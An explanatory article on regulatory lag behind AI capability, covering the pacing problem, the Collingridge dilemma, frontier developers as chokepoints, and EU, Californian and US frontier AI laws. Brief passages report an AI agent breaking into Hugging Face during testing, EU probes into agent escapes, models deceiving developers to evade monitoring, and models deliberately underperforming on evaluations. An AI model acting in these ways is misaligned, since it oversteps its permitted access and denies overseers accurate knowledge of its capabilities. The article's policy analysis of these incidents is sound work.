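# Regulatory lag behind AI capability, and frontier developers as a regulatory chokepoint

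## What regulatory lag and a regulatory chokepoint are

Regulatory lag is the time between the appearance of a technological capability and an enforceable rule that addresses it. A regulatory chokepoint is a stage that an activity must pass through, held by so few actors that regulators can control the activity by regulating them. Both terms come up in debates about advanced artificial intelligence, where systems change within months, laws take years, and a small number of companies train the most capable models.

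The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, is a clear example of regulatory lag. The European Commission adopted its proposal in April 2021, according to the Council of the European Union (2021), well over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal attached duties to AI systems according to their purpose. Software that helps the police judge whether someone will reoffend would carry heavy obligations, while software outside the listed uses would carry few or none. But a model that drafts contracts, writes code and answers medical questions has no single purpose, and Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) points out that the proposal did not define general-purpose AI. Legislators had to write separate rules for such models during the negotiations. They reached a provisional deal in December 2023, according to the European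 Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, an official summary of the procedure.

The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, had general-purpose AI in its drafts of the AI Act a year before ChatGPT's launch. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces a text that kept general-purpose systems outside the law unless someone combined them with a high-risk application. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that a French text brought some of them back in six months later. Just after ChatGPT's launch, the Council still left the hard questions about what the law would require for the Commission to settle later. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, attributes this to lobbying by large technology companies. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed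 Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, by Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, is more favorable to the EU institutions, crediting them with revising the law in mid-negotiation but leaving open whether the revision will prove sufficient in enforcement.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the general claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In *The Laws of Disruption*, a 2009 book on digital technology and business, Downes wrote that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front).

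The word "exponentially" matters to the argument. If some measure of a technology's capability doubles every *d* months and a law takes *T* months to write, the law takes effect against systems 2^(*T*/*d*) times as capable, on that measure, as the ones its drafters studied. With a three-year procedure and a one-year doubling time, the factor is eight. With a six-month doubling time, it is sixty-four. The formula gives the gap in measured capability but not the resulting harm, because doubling a score does not necessarily double the danger.

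In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant described the problem at more length and identified two sources of it. The first is that many statutes assume a static world. In 1958, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare, the US Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, yet Congress did not update the clause until 1996. The second is that legal institutions have slowed down. When a US appeals court took up the Microsoft antitrust case in 2001, the conduct at issue was six years old, and the judges remarked that six years is an eternity in the computer industry.

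The legal scholar Fairfield, however, argues in a book on law and technology that law can keep up, and that lawyers and judges often choose to wait years for a technology to mature. Some apparent lag is therefore deliberate. Fairfield still expects the gap between law and technology to grow unless the overhaul of legal methods begins soon.

Measuring lag also requires a rule for when the lag ends. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, an article about robots that run on general AI models, sets a strict one. A response counts if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, or delivers funded help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu also separates the time institutions need to see a change from the time they need to act on it, which is useful for AI because companies hold much of the early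 evidence. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for the emphasis on enforcement. It surveyed 29 European AI experts, few of them from industry, who broadly agreed that the durability of AI rules will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on technical detail or scope.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Some of the difficulty would remain even with a faster legislature. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that a society knows least about a technology's effects while the technology is still easy to change, and that by the time the harm is plain, change has become expensive and slow. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological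 Determinism* (2018).

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs the reasoning as a formal dilemma in which control fails either because a technology is young and nobody knows what to change, or because it is mature and changing it is too expensive. Collingridge's own example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design and use, but no one could have predicted smog or leaded petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but cities, jobs and other industries depend on the car, a dependence Collingridge called entrenchment.

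Collingridge's dilemma seems distinct from the pacing problem, though the Technology Liberation Front essay treats it as a restatement. The pacing problem concerns speed, so a legislature that worked ten times faster would suffer less from it, but would still have to choose between acting in ignorance and acting late.

Collingridge's remedy was corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes surface quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objected that corrigibility has its own cost, which is as hard to estimate in a technology's early days as the technology's consequences. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution. He also thought the dilemma was too stark, because people learn about a technology gradually. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars, because so much about cars was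 already familiar. A new AI model is partly like that electric car, because its developers have studied earlier models. The comparison fails when a model acquires an ability that earlier models lacked and that its developers did not look for.

### From chip to product

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which made the early case for regulating at this level, used a narrower definition: highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Because the definition covers possible dangers, duties can begin before anyone has confirmed one. The paper concedes that the definition is too imprecise for a statute. Its authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which have a stake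 in such rules.

Making a frontier model starts with chips. Companies such as Nvidia design specialised processors, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan produce them. Tens of thousands of these chips go into a data centre, which supplies power, cooling and the fast connections that let the chips work together on one calculation.

That calculation is training. The chips run the model over a vast body of text, and often images, and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the process takes, counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For the standard kind of language model, engineers estimate it as

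*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of text fragments, or tokens, in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned that figure in 2023 as perhaps more than any model had used until then. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take roughly 8,000 years over it, and 30,000 such chips a little over three months.

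A developer starts using a model internally when training ends, and sometimes before. Staff and paid testers probe it, and engineers may use it for the company's own research. Some models may never leave the company. Anderljung and colleagues describe a developer that keeps a model private and sells only the intellectual property it helps produce.

Developers release models in two main ways. A developer can offer access through a chatbot or a paid API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. The developer keeps the model's trained parameters, also called weights, and can watch for misuse, add safeguards or withdraw the service. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights. Anyone with the hardware can then run and change this open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. Other companies build products on both kinds of model by connecting them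 to search engines and other tools or training them further on their own data, which can give the models abilities that the developer never tested.

A government could intervene at each stage, with different means and against very different numbers of people.

| Stage | Who holds it | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers and manufacturers | License exports, require records of large sales |
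| Data centre | Cloud companies, developers with their own sites | Require reports on very large computing jobs |
| Training | Frontier developers | Require registration, a prior risk assessment and protection against theft; license development |
| Internal use | Frontier developers | Require tests and incident reports, protect whistleblowers |
| Release through an interface | Frontier developers | Require outside testing, license deployment, suspend access |
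| Release as open weights | Frontier developers and others | Require tests before publication; few options afterwards |
| Products | Many thousands of companies and their users | Apply the law of each sector, such as medicine or policing |

Most regulation of technology works at the bottom of this table, as did the original AI Act proposal. Anderljung and colleagues gave reasons for moving up. The users of a general model can't all be listed in advance and include criminals, so rules for hospitals and power stations don't cover all of the risk. Thieves can also steal a model before its release. Anderljung and colleagues therefore consider a licence for development as well as the more familiar licence for deployment, which would work like the approval of a medicine. They find precedents in the special certificates that the United States requires for experimental aircraft and in its registration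 of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. They reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and in 2023 they thought it might be too burdensome for the models then in use.

### How the two ideas meet

Regulators may be able to act sooner, even when law is slow, if they only have to oversee a small set of firms. An inspector can learn about five companies faster than about fifty thousand, and a regulator can change the duties of a few firms more easily than those of a whole economy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on how well societies have managed dangerous technologies, finds support for this in older industries. It concludes that the Collingridge dilemma is real but far from absolute, and counts civil nuclear power and aviation among the successes even though their worst accidents are hard to predict. One reason it gives is that technically competent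 operators manage the risk in relatively few facilities or highly standardised designs, which makes it practical to monitor them and share lessons. The article also lists diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest risks to manage. AI shares the favourable features of nuclear power and aviation during training, but becomes one of these harder cases after release.

The advantage lasts only until other developers catch up. Let *L* be the regulatory lag and *F* the follower lag, the time that other developers or open-weight models take to match a capability first reached at the frontier. A rule that binds only the frontier developers covers every holder of that capability for a period of *F* − *L*. If the rule takes three years and the followers need one, it arrives two years after the capability has spread beyond the firms it binds. Anderljung and colleagues observed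 in 2023 that others commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. A leak can make the follower lag much shorter. Within a week of Meta's announcement of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users had posted the weights online in violation of the terms of access.

Standing duties are one way to bring *L* close to zero. A law can oblige a developer to assess each new frontier model, admit outside testers and report what they find, whatever the model turns out to do, so the duty exists before the capability does. Anderljung and colleagues proposed processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators visibility, and mechanisms to enforce the standards. Reporting also eases the ignorance side of Collingridge's dilemma, because the state learns from the company while the technology is still easy to change. The drawback is that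 some duties will fall on models that prove harmless, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recall that Collingridge preferred many small, flexible units to a few very large ones, so he would probably have distrusted the arrangement for this reason too. He associated long lead times, large unit size, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure with technologies that societies find hard to correct. Frontier AI has at least the last three of these features, which are also much of the reason there are few enough developers to regulate.

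## How far the rules trail the technology

Regulatory lag consists of five intervals. Lawmakers need time to recognise a new capability, to propose a rule for it and to adopt the rule. More time passes before companies have to obey the rule and before an authority can enforce it with orders or fines.

The table gives the dates of these steps for the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, California's law on frontier developers (SB 53), and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. The bill grew out of a warning about Anthropic's AI model Mythos. For the EU and California, the timeline starts with ChatGPT's release because that made the capability obvious to the public, although OpenAI had sold access to similar models earlier.

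| Step | EU, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | Congress, FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | April 2026 (Mythos) |
| Recognition | Late 2021 | By 2024 | April 2026 |
| Proposal | April 2021 (the Act), 2022 (these models) | Early 2025 | June 2026 (draft), July 2026 (bill) |
| Adoption | June 2024 | September 2025 | None by 4 December 2026 |
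| Application | August 2025 | January 2026 | None |
| Power to enforce | August 2026 | January 2026 | None |

### The AI Act

The European proposal and the Council's first debates about general-purpose systems both came before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Even so, the Commission did not gain the power to enforce rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, 1,341 days (about three years and eight months) after the release.

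Legislators used 18 or 19 of those 44 months to finish the law, and the rest passed after they had adopted it. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but none of its requirements applied on that day (Future of Life Institute, 2024). The duties for general-purpose models began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The article on fines for developers of these models took effect a year after the duties did, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, so during that year a company that ignored its duties risked no fine from the Commission.

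Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Four months later it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information but had not yet opened formal proceedings, which it was planning for December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

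Duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as software for hiring or policing, formed the core of the Commission's 2021 proposal but will be the last rules to apply. Most of them were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, on 24 July, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the start to December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, more than seven years after the proposal. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), legislators cite late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay.

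The same regulation's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect much faster, on 2 December 2026, less than five months after legislators adopted it. A single figure for the EU's lag would therefore be misleading, because the delay depends heavily on the rule. A narrow ban needs much less preparation than a system of standards and inspections.

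### The American states

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He signed a lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The veto thus delayed a state law by about a year. Once SB 53 was signed, companies had to comply within about three months, compared with almost 14 months for the EU's duties on general-purpose AI.

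Other states have chosen longer preparation periods. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), from the legal publisher Mondaq. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counted it among three enacted state frontier laws. The audits that SB 315 requires begin in 2028, more than five years after ChatGPT's release.

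State laws can also lose their force. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December President Trump directed a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Draft federal legislation from June 2026 would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes the clause, said "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). If Congress passed such a clause without strong federal duties to replace the state rules, the lag would start again in the states whose rules it blocked.

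### Congress

In April 2026, House Democrat Lori Trahan read that Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for the public because it could find weaknesses in software. During votes that day she spoke to Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, and the two quickly drafted a bill, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is dated 2 June. They then moved its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

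Recognizing the problem and proposing a response took less than four months in total. Two other House members, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, moved even faster, introducing the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their haste may have made the bill somewhat less accurate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether it would cover an incident that, like this one, began in internal testing.

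Congress has stalled on adoption. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the parts of the package could reach the House floor as one bill in December. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill, without the text. By 1 December Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described several bills and drafts in circulation but no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

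Measuring the delay from April 2026 also makes Congress look faster than it has been. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced an AI safety bill in November 2023 and were still revising it nearly three years later, in September 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. In both Washington and Brussels, then, most of the delay came after lawmakers had noticed the technology.

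### How much capability grows during the delay

Converting these dates into a gap in capability requires a measure of capability that grows at a known rate. The most common choice is the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the curve predicts it will complete half the time.

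METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon grew 61-fold in 29 months, doubling about every five months. METR later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to a quarter.

Growth during a delay is again 2^(*T*/*d*), with the delay *T* and the doubling time *d* now in days. The AI Act took about 1,198 days to get from proposal to entry into force. METR's long-run doubling time is about seven months, or 207 days. The delay therefore contains 1,198/207 ≈ 5.8 doublings, and 2^5.8 is about 55. By this measure, the best models of August 2024 could complete tasks about 55 times as long as the best models could in April 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act.

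Growth then appears to have sped up. In 2026 both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated a doubling time of about four months. At that rate, six doublings, another 64-fold increase, would fit in the two years between entry into force and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Multiplied by the earlier growth, that is roughly a 3,500-fold increase between the proposal and the first day the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

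The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, because *d* is in the exponent. The same two years give a factor of about 12 at METR's long-run rate, but almost 300 at the 89-day doubling time that METR estimated in January 2026 for the period since 2024.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.5 | about 12-fold |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| 89 days | 8.2 | almost 300-fold |

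No one can properly check the later part of the trend either, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In the spring of 2026, it put an early version of Mythos, the model that prompted the bill in Congress, at "at least 16 hours".

A bigger problem is that the time horizon measures task length, not risk. Risk may barely change over several doublings, then jump when a model can carry out a whole cyberattack without help. The tasks are also a poor measure of ability in biology, persuasion and the other areas that worry regulators.

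Rules also age at different rates. A list of risky uses, or a threshold based on the largest models of one year, can go out of date much sooner than a duty to test every new frontier model. The 55-fold growth in time horizons therefore illustrates how far the technology can move while a legislature works, but not how badly a particular law fits afterwards. Some of the AI Act's supporters see a poor fit. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament who considers the law ahead of its time, said that when it was adopted "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do", The Indian Express reported.

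### Adoption as the clock

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policy should not be timed by AI capability, because AI changes society at the speed of adoption. They distinguish adoption from two earlier stages, the invention of AI methods and the development of products. A hospital or a bank has to redesign its work, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators before it can rely on a new tool. Their main historical comparison is the electrification of factories, which took around forty years because owners gained little from electric motors until they reorganised the whole factory around them.

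If they are right, a law that takes three years may still arrive in time, because most of the effects it addresses will not have happened yet. Reported harm seems to grow more slowly than measured capability. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field, counted 362 incident reports in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. That is a 55% increase in a year, while a time horizon that doubles every four months would grow eightfold. The comparison is rough, because journalists and users report only some incidents, and the count gives equal weight to a fake photograph and a major cyberattack. The AI Index still describes a widening gap between what AI can do and how well people are prepared to manage it.

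Some adoption has also been fast. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that more than a billion people regularly use the company's products, according to Saxena. This is the company's own figure, and regular use can be as simple as asking a chatbot for recipes, which does not require reorganising a factory. But harms that come directly from conversation, such as bad medical advice or emotional dependence, do not require reorganisation either, so legislators have closer to four years than forty to address them.

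The adoption argument is weakest for capabilities that let very few people do great damage. One capable group can attack a power company with a model that no hospital or bank has adopted. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so no customers had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that defenders get better tools too, and that turning a capability into a successful attack takes work. On that view, the outcome depends on whether defenders adopt the tools faster than attackers do, so slow adoption by hospitals and power companies adds to the danger.

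Adoption is a reasonable measure of regulatory lag for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which concern employers, schools and police forces that take up AI gradually. By that measure, the postponement to December 2027 looks less harmful than it does when measured against the growth in AI capability. Gradual adoption is much less reassuring about delays in rules for frontier developers, because those rules are meant to deal with a dangerous ability before anyone has used it.

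### Law that already applies

In a 2024 survey of European experts by Ojanen and colleagues, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave regulatory gaps. The rest were neutral. About 22 of the 203 people invited answered, so the figure is better evidence of a common opinion among specialists than of what will happen. The respondents were much less sure about the AI Act. About a third thought its risk-based approach would probably be future-proof, about a quarter thought it would not, and the largest group was neutral.

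One panel member, Respondent 7, agreed that regulation necessarily trails innovation but called this "an old argument and not universally true", pointing to the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Both laws avoid naming particular technologies. In this expert's view, people misunderstand the purpose of regulation, which is to set out values that new technologies have to meet.

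The objection fits the GDPR well. The EU adopted it in 2016, long before ChatGPT, and it covered the chatbot from the day of its release. Four months later, in March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, made changes and restored it about a month later. No AI-specific law could have produced a result so quickly. The AI Act is a weaker example, since legislators still had to write separate rules for general-purpose models despite the Act's neutral wording, and had to add the ban on sexual deepfakes two years later.

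Much other law works the same way. Someone injured by a faulty product can sue under tort law, which governs compensation for harm. Consumer agencies can pursue a company that lies about what its chatbot does, and fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Even the American draft that would have blocked state rules on building models left general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws in place, according to Saxena. The dates in the table therefore overstate the delay wherever an older rule already covers the harm.

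Using existing law avoids the delay of proposing and adopting a new rule, but an authority still has to enforce it. Ojanen and colleagues think ChatGPT fails to comply with the GDPR and EU copyright law, and they criticise the authorities for not acting. Italy's order shows that quick action was possible, so the slower response elsewhere looks more like the result of a choice or a staff shortage than of a gap in the law.

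Older laws also tend to apply after the harm is done, and to the person who did it. The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes illustrates the difference. Legislators acknowledge in its recitals that the same conduct may already break criminal law, but they added a rule for the company that supplies the AI system. The company may not put a system on the EU market if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has failed to take reasonable safeguards. An authority can enforce this rule before it has found a victim.

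Laws that apply only after someone is harmed are poorly suited to the worst harms that people fear from frontier models. A claimant has to prove what caused the damage, and a developer may be unable to pay for a disaster. Computer-crime laws commonly require that a person meant to break in, which is hard to show when an AI agent does so against its developer's wishes. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to test its models carefully, but it gives nobody outside the company a right to see the results before release.

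## Why the rules arrive late, and what shortens the delay

AI rules arrive late for at least five reasons. Regulators learn about new capabilities after developers do, laws pass through many stages, technical standards take years to write, agencies have too few specialists, and some governments would rather wait. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a duty to report helps a government that does not know what a new model can do, but it will not speed up a government that has chosen to wait.

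### Developers know first

A developer can test a model for months before anyone outside the company sees it, so lawmakers often know only what the developer tells them. Lori Trahan learned what Mythos could do only because Anthropic announced it, and no federal law required the announcement. If Anthropic had said nothing, Congress might have learned of the capability only after someone used it.

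California has tried to fix this by requiring developers to report. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also submit summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The AI Act similarly requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold, which can happen well before release, and to report serious incidents later.

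These duties speed up recognition less than the short deadlines suggest, because SB 53 defines an incident mainly by the harm it has done. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. One kind of warning sign counts before anyone is hurt, namely a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A newly discovered ability to break into banks would not qualify on its own, though the developer might include it in the quarterly summaries it writes.

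Someone also has to receive the reports and act on them. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the US Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the two offices in that department best placed to collect AI incident reports have no mandate to demand them. Mehta proposes a national coordinator that would pass each report to a standing group of specialists in cyberattacks, biology, loss of control or model theft. Each group would agree its first steps in advance, such as cutting a model off from the network, so nobody has to decide during an emergency who is responsible.

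A developer can't report a capability it hasn't found. Mehta cites experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately underperformed. Both the company and any regulator relying on those results would learn about the capability late.

### Many steps to a law

A bill in the US Congress normally starts in a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing. It then needs a majority in the House of Representatives and, in practice, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, the number needed to end debate. Neither party has 60 seats, so an AI bill needs support from both. The main way around this is a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority but is reserved for taxes and spending. Supporters of the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws put it in a budget bill partly to avoid the 60-vote requirement.

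Members can wait at each stage. The Indian Express reported that some of Trahan's colleagues wanted to leave a technically difficult subject until after the November 2026 elections, while others did not want to restrain an industry that Trump hoped to keep free of regulation. It also reported that the bill went through several revisions amid heavy lobbying.

A statute often leaves the details to an agency. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, answers the important ones and publishes a final version, which companies can then challenge in court. This can be slow even when Congress isn't involved. The Biden administration set up a reporting scheme for developers by executive order, and ten months later, in September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring them to report every quarter. It had not completed the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later.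 An executive order is quick to issue, but the next president can cancel it in a day, whereas the Senate's 60-vote hurdle makes a law harder to repeal.

Delegation shortens the procedure because a legislature passes a law once and lets another body update the parts most likely to go out of date. The EU and California both describe their frontier rules as able to keep up with technology, but they have delegated very different powers.

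| | AI Act, Article 51 | SB 53, section 22757.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | European Commission | California Department of Technology |
| What it can do | Change the compute threshold, add benchmarks and indicators | Recommend new definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer |
| When | Whenever the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art | Every year, starting by 1 January 2027 |
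| What follows | Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which either can extend by three more | The Legislature has to pass a new bill |

The Commission can therefore change the threshold within months, while the Californian department can only give advice. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) lists the annual review under the heading "Responsiveness", but the review only helps lawmakers notice a problem sooner, and they still have to propose and adopt a solution. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments for its first report until the end of May 2026, and the Legislature can ignore that report. One advantage of the review over an ad hoc revision is that the department must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether an outsider could check.

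European delegation has limits too. As Verfassungsblog reported in 2023, Parliament wanted the Commission to be able to add entire fields to the list of high-risk uses. The final Act lets the Commission add new uses only within the eight fields that legislators chose, such as policing and education. Adding a ninth field still requires the full legislative procedure. The restriction has a democratic rationale, because delegation moves decisions away from elected politicians. Emborg, who wrote the Verfassungsblog essay, thinks the safeguards are adequate because Parliament or the Council can block any change and take the power back.

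In the United States, delegation has become riskier. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency could apply an old law to a new technology and expect judges to defer. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. In other cases, the Court has required agencies to have clear authorization from Congress before deciding questions of great economic and political importance.

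Congress can still delegate explicitly. If a statute requires an agency to define "frontier model" and revise the definition every year, courts have to respect that choice, though they will check that the agency stays within the limits of its authority. *Loper Bright* mostly hurts agencies that must rely on general language written before anyone had thought of the problem. Lawmakers who write an AI statute therefore have to anticipate which parts will need updating, which is hard with a technology they do not yet understand.

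Mehta's proposal would avoid some of this by letting requirements adjust automatically, as bank rules do when they require more capital for riskier loans. It estimates how much damage a misaligned model *m* could do with a formula,

ECAR(*m*) = *C*(*m*) · *A*(*m*) · *R*(*m*),

where ECAR stands for effective compute-at-risk, *C* is training compute, *A* measures how independently the model can act, and *R* measures how many systems and users it reaches. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, with 1 set at the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Suppose a developer connects a model to more products and *R* rises from 0.2 to 0.8. ECAR quadruples, and the developer must do more testing, submit to more audits or slow down deployment, without any new rule. Because the scales are relative, they move with the frontier.

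Mehta acknowledges that the formula scores a very capable model sealed off from the world as almost harmless until someone connects it, because its *R* is close to zero. Mehta therefore adds a minimum value of *R* for such models. All of the inputs are also estimates. An authority would still have to settle how to estimate them and which levels trigger stricter controls before the automatic part could save any time.

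### Standards that take years

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Companies and inspectors need more precise requirements, which EU legislators left to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. A company that follows their official standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the law those standards cover. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The organisations missed it, which contributed to the postponement of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

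Standards committees are slow largely by design. They seek consensus among experts, most of whom work for the companies that will use the standards, and then send drafts to national bodies for comments and votes. The California Chamber of Commerce regards this as a strength. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a Californian bill, quotes at length a letter in which the chamber praised established organisations for bringing together thousands of specialists over many years. The chamber doubted that a commission of seven people could do the same job.

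Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that waiting for the committees is a mistake even if they eventually finish. Their example is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A company that follows it must set objectives such as fairness, assess the impact of its systems and keep records. But the company chooses the objectives and how to measure them, so the standard leaves the hardest technical questions open.

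Hadfield and Clark also doubt that engineers should answer all of those questions. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body in Philadelphia, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about how an AI system should balance fairness between groups, and Hadfield and Clark think elected governments should settle such disputes. Their argument is strongest for hiring or credit decisions. For frontier models the aim is often closer to the boiler case, because almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help build a biological weapon. Even there, it is a political choice how much risk to accept and how much useful research to give up because a cautious model would refuse to assist it.

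For general-purpose models, the EU found a faster substitute. Between September 2024 and July 2025, independent experts drafted a Code of Practice with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. They finished two months after the AI Act's deadline but three weeks before developers' duties began. The Code turns the Act's short provisions on testing, risk assessment and incident reporting into a list of commitments. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that they comply in some other way.

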